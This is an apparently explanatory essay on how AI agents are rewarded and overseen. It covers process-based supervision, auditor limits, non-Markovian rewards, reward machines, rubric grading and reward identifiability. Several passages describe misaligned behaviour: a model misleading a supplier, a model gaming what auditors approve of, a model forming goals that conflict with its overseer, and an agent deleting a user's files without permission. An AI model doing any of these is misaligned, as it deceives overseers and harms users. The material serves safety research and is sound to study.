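Suppose one of the emails misleads a supplier and wins the project a discount. Outcome training would reinforce the email because the project did better. Under this procedure, the discount doesn't affect the training signal, so the email is reinforced only if an auditor approved of it in advance.

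Karnofsky's proposal allows the model to think for five hours in a way no human can follow, provided it stays isolated during that time, whereas Ought wants to limit how much hidden computation goes into each step. Byrnes first read Karnofsky's proposal as a claim that people would know what the AI was doing, and objected that every readable step is produced by an unreadable process. He came to think that the protection comes from isolating the model and cutting the training signal between steps.

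On that reading, Byrnes agrees that the method solves a real problem, because training would no longer reinforce small, unnoticed acts of manipulation in the world until they became large ones. Training would still favour proposals that look better than they are. Byrnes also thinks a model could still acquire long-term preferences. Predicting an auditor's opinion involves predicting the future, and a preference for certain futures would usually help the model propose steps the auditor likes. Training could then strengthen that preference until a situation arose in which it conflicted with the auditor's wishes. Karnofsky considers this less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. Neither has direct evidence about the kind of system they have in mind.

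### What the overseer doesn't know

Byrnes's stronger complaint is about performance. Christiano had already noted that Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able, because an action has to look good to both. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good. Byrnes argues that for very capable systems this loss of performance, often called an "alignment tax", could be so large that the system achieves nothing significant.

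Byrnes thinks that comparing the model to an employee who doesn't care about the company makes the arrangement sound too normal. Even a lazy employee knows that a supplier will answer today's email and that the boss will ask about it next week. The model behaves more like someone who believes that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then judge the draft. It has no stake in the project beyond the next rating. Only the auditor is trying to make the project succeed, so the model has no reason to do anything the auditor can't recognize as useful.

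Suppose the model is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. Byrnes adds that the audit must be able to pick out a good proposal from a thousand or a million similar ones that wouldn't help the project, not just accept the good one.

The more questions the model can choose from, the more accurate the auditor has to be, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one question is useful and worth 1, the others are worth 0, and the auditor's ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. With two questions, the useful one gets the higher rating about 99 per cent of the time. With a thousand, it comes top only about half the time, and with a million, about 7 per cent of the time. The damage depends on whether the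 model can predict the errors, so systematic blind spots are much worse than inconsistency. If the errors vary randomly from one audit to the next, the useful question still has the highest expected rating, and the model should choose it.

Requests for information are also hard to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, the model asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure of the rules. It may already know the rules and have learned that auditors like cautious requests. Without a way to read the model's internal states, the auditor can reward only requests that seem likely to resolve the model's confusion, and these may not be the requests that actually resolve it. The auditor also wouldn't reward a good action whose reasons nobody can explain, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

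These arguments depend on the kind of AI involved. Byrnes assumed a future system that learns and plans somewhat like a human brain, and warned that his conclusions might not carry over to language models. He allowed that the tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023, and worried that his objections had good answers he hadn't found. His updates of January and September 2025 leave the criticism unchanged, adding only that the idea is now also called MONA, after a training method that researchers have since tested.

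### Paying for the judgments

Even a knowledgeable overseer costs money. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs six minutes to judge a step. A training run with 100,000 tasks of 50 steps each contains five million steps, which would cost $50 million to judge. Auditing one step in a hundred reduces the cost to $500,000, but then the model must generalize from the sample to the unaudited steps. If a program can check the final results, each additional check costs almost nothing.

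Another commenter on Ought's essay argued that developers should spend their limited human supervision on specifying the outcome better. A system with one known objective may be easier to predict than an equally capable one assembled from thousands of lines of human-written code, and developers can search automatically for inputs that make it fail. The argument is persuasive for software with a clear specification, where an hour of an expert's work may produce a test that works on every later attempt. It doesn't help much with the thirty-year forecast, because a better description of a good result won't make the result arrive sooner.

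The overseer must make far more judgments if it evaluates every plan an agent considers, as well as the steps it proposes. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes estimates that a person considers several plans a second, or millions a year. A workforce of AI systems would need billions or trillions of evaluations. He concludes that a learned model would have to replace the human overseer, which would reintroduce the reward model and its errors.

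### Making the overseer stronger

Christiano had anticipated some of this. In his hypothetical judgment, Hugh can use assistants, powerful computers and far more time than anyone could spend on a real decision. Arthur can also help Hugh supervise a more capable successor. Christiano even lets Hugh use "the benefit of hindsight". Karnofsky's version rules that out because it rewards a plan regardless of how it turns out.

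For today's language-model agents, AI help seems a fairly good answer to the aeroplane example. Much of the project's history is in a log, and a second copy of the model can read the whole log before rating the next proposal. The auditor then doesn't have to redo the design to see why the bolts matter. But the copy may share the first model's mistakes, and some of the reasons for a proposal may not appear in the log. Karnofsky identifies another weakness. If one AI accuses another of deception, a human still has to decide which to believe, and may not be able to follow the dispute.

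Breaking the work into smaller tasks could also let the whole system outperform its overseer. Christiano suggests that Hugh could rate a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, instead of its final moves. Each choice might be easy to judge, but billions of them together could lead to a move Hugh would never have found. Ought hopes for the same result, and treats dividing up a task as another task that a model can learn. This is promising for work that splits into independent parts, such as screening papers for a review. It is harder to see how it helps when a step makes sense only as part of the whole design.

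The remaining reply is to accept the loss. Christiano argues that if Arthur is more capable than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence goes to waste, and people can fix that by trial and error. A hospital might reasonably prefer an agent that misses some clever improvements to one that makes changes nobody on the staff understands. Competition makes the loss harder for AI developers to accept. Byrnes measures it by comparing a team that uses the method with a rival that builds the most powerful system it can. If the gap is large, the cautious team may lose its customers or its lead.

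In the 2026 essay, Byrnes still rejects iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's programme for building stronger overseers step by step, because he doesn't think its algorithms would work very well. But he thinks human pride shows that something like approval-direction is possible. A person who admires an honest mentor may refuse to deceive that mentor, even when the deception would win praise, because they imagine the mentor's disapproval while still considering the plan. Similarly, an AI that evaluated plans with a model of its overseer's present judgment would reject a plan to brainwash the overseer into approving later.

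Simulating the overseer's approval doesn't fill gaps in the overseer's knowledge. If an AI working on nanotechnology considers a plan involving concepts its overseer has never encountered, a faithful imitation of the overseer can't evaluate it. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that build up from ideas the simulated overseer does understand. Another asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Training on outcomes would provide some of that correction when a plan failed. Overseers who judge only in foresight could study past failures and change how they rate, but this would bring information about outcomes back into the reward.

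## The case for judging the whole course of action

An agent that asks its user for permission and then deletes a folder takes the same two actions, and leaves the disk in the same state, as one that deletes the folder and then asks. Most people would object only to the second agent, because the order matters to them. Similarly, whether going to the cinema on Saturday breaks a promise depends on what the agent promised earlier. Fairness often depends on past actions too, because it can require applying the same standard to everybody. A reward on results or single steps can miss these properties even when its designer knows exactly what they want, so some people argue that the judge should score the whole course of action.

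### A task that no reward on single steps can express

Suppose an AI system marks two exam scripts, one after the other, and can mark each strictly or leniently. The school accepts either standard as long as both students get the same one. When the system reaches the second script, its state contains only that script and no record of how it marked the first.

A reward on states and actions then consists of four numbers. The rewards for strict and lenient marking are $a$ and $b$ on the first script, and $c$ and $d$ on the second.

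| First script | Second script | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | $a + \gamma c$ | Yes |
| Lenient | Lenient | $b + \gamma d$ | Yes |
| Strict | Lenient | $a + \gamma d$ | No |
| Lenient | Strict | $b + \gamma c$ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $a + b + \gamma(c + d)$, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger, so no choice of numbers works. A transition reward doesn't help either, because the second script comes next whichever standard the system used on the first. If the school gave a reward of 1 for each strict mark, "always lenient" would come last, below both unfair policies.

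This is a variant of a counterexample that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use to test what ordinary rewards can express. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state) and ignores everything before it. They consider three ways in which a designer might specify a task:

- A set of acceptable policies, such as the two fair ways of marking.
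- An ordering of policies, which can also rank the bad ones and can leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. This could rank reaching a goal safely within thirty steps above everything else.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, for each kind of task it considers, some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction, provided it always moves in the same one.

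A single policy is much easier to specify. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the designer can assign a reward of 1 to that action and -1 to any other. Specifying a reward is harder when several different behaviours are acceptable, or when the ranking of imperfect ones matters. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the ranking usually matters, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy.

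Abel and colleagues also give a fast test for whether a suitable reward exists. For each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, the test computes how often the agent would visit each state on average, giving later visits less weight. It then searches for rewards under which the acceptable policies all earn the same expected total and exceed the other policies by the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

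"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" reports tests of whether random sets of acceptable policies had a suitable reward in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had none, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Such cases are therefore not rare, but the tests don't measure how often real tasks lack a suitable reward, since nobody chooses a task by picking policies at random.

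### Fair shares, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate study three families of tasks that people care about, one of which combines several objectives. Suppose a robot has an hour to spare and can help either Ann or Ben. Its help is worth 1 to the person who gets it and 0 to the other. If the aim is to maximize the smaller of their two expected benefits, tossing a coin scores 0.5 and always helping the same person scores 0. But under any single reward, the expected value of the coin toss is the average of the values of helping Ann and helping Ben, so the toss can't rank above both.

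A single Markov reward can provably replace several only when the designer's preferences amount to a weighted sum of those rewards. Outside a few degenerate cases, it therefore can't express the goal of protecting the worst-off person, giving one objective strict priority, or maximizing one objective once another has reached a minimum.

Judging the whole trajectory doesn't automatically solve the problem. The record "the robot helped Ann" is the same whether the robot tossed a coin or simply favours Ann, so the record must also include the toss.

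Caution about risk causes a different problem. Many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this by applying to the total a curve that flattens out, such as a square root. The certain option then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Taking the square root of each step's reward gives a different result. Two steps worth 1 each should score $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ together, but their separate square roots add up to 2.

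Skalse and Abate show that no other choice of step rewards works either, at least for discount rates of 0.5 or more. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their returns differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including ones that are impossible in a particular environment. A designer who knows the environment in detail can sometimes find a reward that works there, but it may fail elsewhere.

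The last family, modal tasks, concerns what an agent could have done. Suppose a robot must always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. If a door locks behind the robot in one building but stays open in another, a penalty for going through the door is right in the first building and pointless in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can always write an ordinary reward for a modal task in one known environment, but that no ordinary reward works in all environments unless the task never depended on what was possible.

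This result also limits trajectory rewards. If the robot goes through the door and never tries to come back, its trajectory is identical in both buildings. A judge can't tell from the trajectory alone whether the robot gave up its way back, and also has to know about the lock.

### When a sum of rewards is enough

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a designer's preferences must be like for this to hold. They begin with preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, and require four standard conditions from the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

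- Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

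Under these conditions, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the designer prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. The reward for a step $t$ can then be the change in utility that it brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These changes add up to the utility of the whole history. Any preferences that meet the four conditions, including preferences about promises, can therefore be expressed as a sum of rewards if the reward can depend on the entire past. But a reward that general may be impossible to compute, and allowing it rules out almost nothing, because for any behaviour, including gathering power, there is some history-based reward that favours it.

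A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Put the same step $t$ in front of two possible futures, A and B. In terms of utility, the condition says

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse which one is better.

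Someone who keeps promises violates this condition. Suppose going to the cinema is normally 2 points better than helping a friend move house, but helping is 3 points better after a promise to help. Then $\gamma$ would have to be $-1.5$ after the promise. The school also violates the condition, because marking the second script strictly is better after a strict first mark and worse after a lenient one.

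Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, arrange similar conditions from weakest to strongest.

| Condition, added to the first four | What it requires | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past never changes which future is better | A reward for each step, and a multiplier on everything after it |
| Additivity | The past never changes how much better one future is | A plain sum of step rewards |
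| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final states matter | The value of the final state minus that of the starting state |

Only the result matters in chess and tennis, while the whole performance matters in gymnastics and diving. Judging only outcomes requires the strongest assumption about what people want, and summing step rewards requires a weaker one. Judging whole histories requires only the original four conditions.

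Some rule-followers break one of those four as well. A person who refuses to accept any chance of telling a lie, however small, violates continuity. A designer can approximate such a rule with a large penalty, but the agent will then risk a lie if the chance is small enough. If success is worth 100, doing nothing is worth 0 and a lie is worth −9,900, the agent will take any gamble on success in which the chance of lying is below 1 per cent. Preferring a coin toss between Ann and Ben violates independence. A limit on average breakages can violate it too, as Bowling and colleagues show for constraints in general, because mixing a plan that exceeds the limit with a very safe one can bring the average back under it.

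Combining goals that look harmless separately can also make the past matter. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount rate of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount rate of 0.9. Working forever scores 3.00, while playing for one day and then working forever gets the highest score, 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it plays forever and scores 1.00. To carry out the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played for a day.

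Pitis proves that no Markov reward on the original states can combine arbitrary objectives with different discount rates while meeting a few reasonable requirements. One of them is dynamic consistency, which means an agent's preferences today about a choice it will face tomorrow must match the preferences it will have tomorrow. An earlier paper, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), also requires dynamic consistency and assumes that preferences about the future don't depend on the past.

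A promise-keeper can still be rational, because whether the past matters depends on what the state leaves out. For this reason, *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences relative to a chosen description of the state. If the state records that the agent has promised to help, going to the cinema after making that promise and going without having made it become different options, and the reversal disappears.

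### Adding the missing memory

This memory is usually added with a small automaton called a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a node that means "no coffee yet". When the robot picks up the coffee, the machine moves to a second node, and it gives a reward of 1 if the robot then reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the run ends with no reward. The reward is Markov in the robot's position and the machine's node together, but not in the position alone.

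The exam needs only three nodes before it ends: nothing marked yet, first script marked strictly, and first script marked leniently. The machine gives a reward of 1 when the second mark matches the first. This simple fix answers the expressivity objection for any task whose relevant history we can list in advance. A machine with finitely many nodes can't keep an unlimited count, such as the number of times a robot has entered a room, but few everyday rules need one.

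The harder problem is deciding which past events the reward should depend on. A reward machine needs a separate function that detects these events, such as "picked up the coffee" or "made a promise". If the designer never thought of promises, the machine has no state for them.

Pitis describes a construction that would always produce the right memory. It treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same ranking of all possible future plans. But sorting histories this way requires already knowing the preferences. The number of resulting states can also be uncountably infinite, even if the environment has finitely many.

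Learning the memory from data is difficult too. *FORM* (2025) notes that learning a reward machine soon becomes infeasible as the numbers of nodes and observable events grow. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* proves that a reward machine can be inferred from how an expert acts after histories of up to $|S|u^2$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u$ is the largest number of nodes the machine might have. With 100 states and at most three nodes, these histories can be up to 900 steps long. The method needs fewer histories because it chooses which ones to examine, but the paper demonstrates it only on small grid worlds. It also assumes that the expert already remembers the right things.

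A person who reads a complete record can notice that an agent broke a promise on page 30, even if nobody told them to watch for promises. For most real tasks, this is a better argument for judging whole trajectories than the impossibility theorems are. Adding memory can get around many of the theorems, but the designer still has to know which memory to add.

### What happens to the judgment in training

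Training can discard what someone judging the whole course of action notices. When people compare short clips of a robot or a game, the standard method scores each clip by adding up rewards for its steps. People see the whole clip, but this method treats their judgment of it as a sum of judgments about its steps. Skalse and Abate warn that most reward-learning algorithms make this assumption and that it will often be wrong. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and calls for reward learning that works with more of them.

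Suppose the judges in the exam example compare every fair pair of marks with every unfair pair equally often, and always choose the fair one. Each comparison that favours strict marking of a script is matched by one that favours lenient marking. The best-fitting step rewards are therefore equal, and the model gives each option a 50 per cent chance in every comparison, even though the judges are perfectly consistent. More data of this kind wouldn't help.

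Reward models for chatbots avoid this failure because they score a complete response directly and don't have to build the score from separate steps. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that such a score can still be written as a sum of token rewards, where each token's reward is the score of the text including it minus the score of the text before it. This decomposition works only if the model's internal representation distinguishes every partial response from every other.

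The sum is exact, but it doesn't show which part of the response was good. Suppose a response has three parts and a total score of 8. If the model scores the unfinished text at 2 after the first part and 7 after the second, the parts get 2, 5 and 1. If it instead gives scores of 6 and then 1, the parts get 6, −5 and 7. Judges who rated only finished responses gave no evidence for choosing between these two divisions of the total.

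Another approach is to grade a whole response or agent transcript against written criteria, often called a rubric. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics as training rewards for tasks whose answers a program can't check. A person or a language model reads the transcript, decides which criteria it meets and adds up the points. For the agent that has to free disk space, a rubric might give 4 points for freeing the space, 4 for never deleting the user's files without permission, and 2 for an accurate final report. The grader can check whether the agent got permission before deleting files, which can't be determined from the disk's final state or from each action judged separately.

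The weights still have to be chosen carefully. An agent that deletes the files without asking and reports this honestly gets 6 points, the same as an agent that asks, accepts the user's refusal and deletes nothing. If permission is meant to be a requirement, the rubric should give no points to a run that deletes files without it.

Written criteria can also clarify which question judges should answer. Pitis points out that when people compare bare trajectories, it is unclear whether they should judge what happened or what could have happened. Suppose an agent deletes a folder without looking inside, and the folder turns out to contain only temporary files. One judge might approve because nobody lost anything, while another objects to the risk. If the criterion is "checked the contents before deleting," both judges should conclude that the agent failed it.

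Audits of cheating, such as the one by Kouremetis, already depend on reading whole runs, because the result alone doesn't show whether an agent looked up the answer. But a grader can still miss things, and can't judge events that the transcript omits.

Even an accurate grade for a whole run doesn't show which step earned it. Suppose four attempts at the disk task score 10, 10, 6 and 6. GRPO then gives every token in the two weaker attempts an advantage of −1, including those in which the agent carefully worked out how much space it needed. Over many runs, useful steps should appear more often in the better attempts, so averaging gradually separates their credit from the noise.

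Estimating one step's effect from total scores can take a lot of data. If a run has 40 independent steps, each equally likely to add 1 point or nothing, the 39 steps other than the one being studied give the total a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. Detecting that one step's effect at two standard errors takes about 156 graded runs, although the same runs provide evidence about all 40 steps. A reliable judge of steps could score each step the first time it appeared.

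When a fault belongs to the whole path, more data may not settle who or what is to blame. Suppose the system marks one exam script strictly and the next leniently. Changing either mark would make the result fair, so neither is the mistake by itself. A grader could blame the second mark because the first had already set the standard. The training algorithm would then have a specific step to correct, but only because the grader had chosen a convention for assigning blame.

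## What data can reveal about a reward, and when it transfers

Several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations or comparisons equally well, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish between them. A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one candidate.

The rewards that the data cannot rule out often do no harm, because they may all lead to the same behaviour. Data pass a test from Skalse and colleagues if any two rewards that would produce the same data also produce the same result in the application, such as the same best policy. The same data can pass this test for the building where the designer collected them but fail it for another building.

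### Moving reward along a path

One source of ambiguity is that reward can move between earlier and later steps without changing what is best. Ng, Harada and Russell described the basic case in 1999. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which must be 0 wherever the task has ended. Potential shaping then changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

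Over a trajectory of $n$ steps, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. The remaining term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ is zero if the task has ended and shrinks towards zero if it goes on forever. The return of every trajectory from $s_0$ therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Since the starting state doesn't depend on the policy, the same policies remain optimal.

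Suppose the hall H on the delivery robot's long route has a potential of 5, and every other state has 0. Entering the hall now gives a reward of $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and delivering from the hall gives $10 - 5 = 5$. The return is $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$, the same as before. If the robot turned back from the hall to S, it would receive a reward of $-5$, which after discounting cancels the 4.5 it gained by entering.

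If the designer stores the 4.5 as a reward for the action "long" at S, it makes no difference in the original house, because that action always leads to the hall. But if somebody rearranges the corridors so that the action leads back to S, the robot can circle forever, collecting 4.5 each time, for a return of $4.5/(1-0.9) = 45$. The full formula would give zero reward for a step from S to S, but the stored number doesn't depend on where the step ends. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any shaped state-action reward can fail this way when an action starts leading somewhere new.

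Shaping terms cancel only at the discount rate they were built for, so a new rate can also lead the robot to choose the wrong route, even in the same house. Suppose the short route still breaks the vase and returns 5, and the robot now discounts at 0.4. Under the original reward the long route returns 4, so the robot should take the short one. Under the shaped reward the long route returns $4.5 + 0.4 \times 5 = 6.5$, so the robot takes the long one.

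### Moving reward between outcomes

Reward can also move sideways, between the different results of one action. Two rewards differ by S'-redistribution if every action in every state has the same average reward under both:

$$E_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R_1(s,a,s')] = E_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s')]$$

Suppose the short route breaks the vase half the time. One reward gives 10 for a delivery with the vase intact and 0 for one with the vase broken. Another reverses these values. Both average 5 on the short route, less than the 9 for the long route through the hall, so an expert with either reward would take the long route. Watching the expert, for however long, would not show whether the expert prefers the vase intact or broken.

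If somebody then moves the vase so that taking the short route always breaks it, the first reward makes that route worth 0 and the second makes it worth 10. A robot trained on the second reward would take the short route and break the vase.

Potential shaping and S'-redistribution are almost the only changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same in a fixed environment. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses Skalse and Abate's result that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant.

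The result matters for anyone trying to measure how wrong a learned reward is. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading. Rewards of 10 and 1,000 for a delivery are far apart but lead to the same behaviour, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together and lead to opposite behaviour. STARC therefore removes the harmless differences before it measures anything. One way to do this is to pick any policy, work out its value $V$ in each state under the reward, and replace each reward by

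$$E_{s'}[R(s,a,s') - V(s) + \gamma V(s')]$$

In the house where the short route always breaks the vase, the robot's policy of always using the long route gives S a value of 9 and the hall a value of 10 under the original reward. The reward for the short route becomes $5 - 9 = -4$, the reward for entering the hall becomes $0 - 9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, and the reward for delivering from the hall becomes $10 - 10 = 0$. Under the shaped reward, the hall's value is 5 instead of 10, but the three results are the same. STARC then divides each set of results by its overall size, to remove the scale, and takes the distance between the two sets.

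A small distance between two rewards guarantees that optimizing one loses little reward under the other, while a large distance means the loss can be large in the worst case. But the distance is calculated for fixed dynamics, so a small distance in one building doesn't guarantee a small loss in another.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with each of several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply and a fixed environment.

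| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The expected return of each action in each state (the Q-function) | S'-redistribution |
| The policy of a noisily rational expert, who picks better actions more often | S'-redistribution and potential shaping |
| The policy of a perfect expert, who picks only the best actions | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and the reward for steps the system can never reach |
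| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | The reward for impossible steps |

Comparisons do well here partly because the judge sees what happened. When a judge compares a run where the vase survives with one where it breaks, the judgment shows which result is better. An expert's choice of route doesn't show this, because the expert chooses before knowing the result.

An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about a reward than a perfect one. Under the usual model, people rarely confuse options that are far apart in value, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates how large the differences are. The same is true of comparisons. Suppose a judge consistently ranks a clean, quick delivery first, a slow delivery second and a broken vase last. The judge's scores could be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 9 and 8.5. If the short route breaks the vase half the time, it averages 5 on the first set of scores,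 which is worse than the slow delivery, and 9.25 on the second, which is better. The ranking fits both sets of scores, but if the judge sometimes erred, the error rates would show how large the gaps are.

The result for fragments is the most encouraging one in the table, and it needs the strongest assumptions. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which contains no steps and has a return of zero. If judges prefer the step with probability $P$, its reward is

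$$R = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable the judges are. With $\beta = 1$, a step that judges prefer to nothing 73 per cent of the time has a reward of about 1. But people may have no clear idea how to compare entering a hall with nothing at all, and their mistakes needn't follow this formula.

Judges usually compare clips of equal length, so a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out. The constant is harmless if the task never ends, but if the task can end, it may determine whether the robot finishes. If we add 2 to the reward at every step of the delivery task, the long route returns $2 + 0.9 \times 12 = 12.8$, while waiting at S forever returns $2/(1-0.9) = 20$.

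Combining different kinds of data can also leave less ambiguity about the reward than using either kind alone. For example, action values rule out potential shaping but leave S'-redistribution open. Exact scores for full trajectories rule out S'-redistribution and some, but not all, potential shaping.

### How far the ambiguity can spread in a new environment

Most of the sources in the table are good enough for a designer who only wants the best policy in the environment where the data came from. They may not be enough if the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learner can't rule out S'-redistribution, then for any average values we choose for the actions whose effects have changed, some reward that fits the training data perfectly has those values in the new environment. This holds however small the change is.

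The proof needs only two equations per action. Suppose the short route used to break the vase 50 per cent of the time and now breaks it 60 per cent of the time. Let $x$ be the reward for an intact delivery and $y$ the reward for a broken one. The training data require an average of 5. To make the short route look as though it is now worth 100, solve

$$0.5x + 0.5y = 5, \qquad 0.4x + 0.6y = 100$$

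The answer is $x = -470$ and $y = 480$. A solution always exists, because two different probability distributions can't be multiples of each other.

This worst case requires extreme rewards. If the designer knows that both rewards lie between 0 and 10, the new average must lie between 4 and 6, and the robot still takes the long route. A learner biased toward small rewards would probably never produce −470. A sensible limit on the size of rewards therefore removes much of the danger when the dynamics change only slightly. Such a limit doesn't help when the vase always breaks, because the average can then be anything from 0 to 10.

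A designer can also narrow the set of candidates by restricting the reward's domain. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, S'-redistribution is impossible because the reward can't vary with the next state. Skalse and colleagues show that action values then identify the reward completely. Potential shaping can still remain, and in a deterministic environment all of it does, because the current state and action determine the next state. This is how the 4.5 for entering the hall could become a reward for the action "long".

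Restricting the domain adds no information about vases. A state-action reward gives the short route a score of 5 whether the expert wants to protect the vase or smash it.

Tying the reward to the state the robot reaches works better here. Suppose the designer knows the average reward of every action. On the long route, delivering from the hall always leaves the vase intact and gives a reward of 10, so a delivery with the vase intact must be worth 10 on the short route too. The short route averages 5, so a delivery that breaks the vase must be worth 0, which rules out the vase-smashing reward. Without the long route, the designer would know only that the two rewards add up to 10. An expert's behaviour doesn't reveal average rewards directly, because the same behaviour is optimal for rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

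### What an expert's choices reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly which rewards fit an expert's behaviour. They assume that the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight $\lambda$, which makes the expert choose better actions more often without ever ruling out the others. For any observed policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state, there is exactly one reward that would make $\pi$ the best policy and $v$ its value:

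$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The first term comes from the data. The other two are potential shaping, with $-v$ as the potential, and the observer can choose $v$ freely.

Counting variables gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a state-action reward has $nk$ numbers. A policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves $n$ free variables in the reward, one for each state. In a building with 100 positions and 4 actions, the reward has 400 numbers and the policy determines 300 combinations of them.

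If the robot is an expert of this kind with $\lambda = 1$, it takes the long route about 98 per cent of the time. An observer can infer from this a gap of 4 between the two actions (9 against 5). But the robot would behave the same if entering the hall were worth 9 at once and delivering were worth nothing. The observer can therefore tell how much better the long route is, but not when the reward arrives.

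Watching the same expert with a different discount rate can settle that. Suppose the robot discounts at 0.5 and now takes each route half the time. The two sets of observations give

$$r_{\text{long}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{deliver}} - r_{\text{short}} = 4, \qquad r_{\text{long}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{deliver}} - r_{\text{short}} = 0$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $0.4\,r_{\text{deliver}} = 4$, so the reward for delivering from the hall is 10. The reward for the first step of the short route must then be 5 higher than the reward for entering the hall. Changing the discount rate separates immediate rewards from later ones because it changes only the weight of the later ones. Comparing two environments can also separate them. If an action leads somewhere new in the second building, the change in the expert's preference shows how much of the action's appeal came from where it used to lead.

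Cao and colleagues prove that two such observations identify the reward up to a constant, provided the cases differ enough that any non-constant change to the reward would alter at least one expert's behaviour. The robot's house doesn't meet this condition. The robot never returns to S, so adding 3 to the reward for both actions there wouldn't change its behaviour at either discount rate. In a house where it could return, the extra 3 might make it keep coming back. Two discount rates don't help if every action in a state has the same effects, because the expert's choice then doesn't affect the future.

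An approaching deadline can also help identify a reward. On the last step, only the immediate reward and any terminal reward matter, while one step earlier the expert must also consider the step that follows. Extending work by Kim and colleagues, Cao and colleagues show that an observer who knows the terminal reward can often identify a reward that stays fixed over time by watching how behaviour changes as the deadline nears. This requires that the expert's actions be varied enough and that, after some fixed number of steps, the expert could be in any state.

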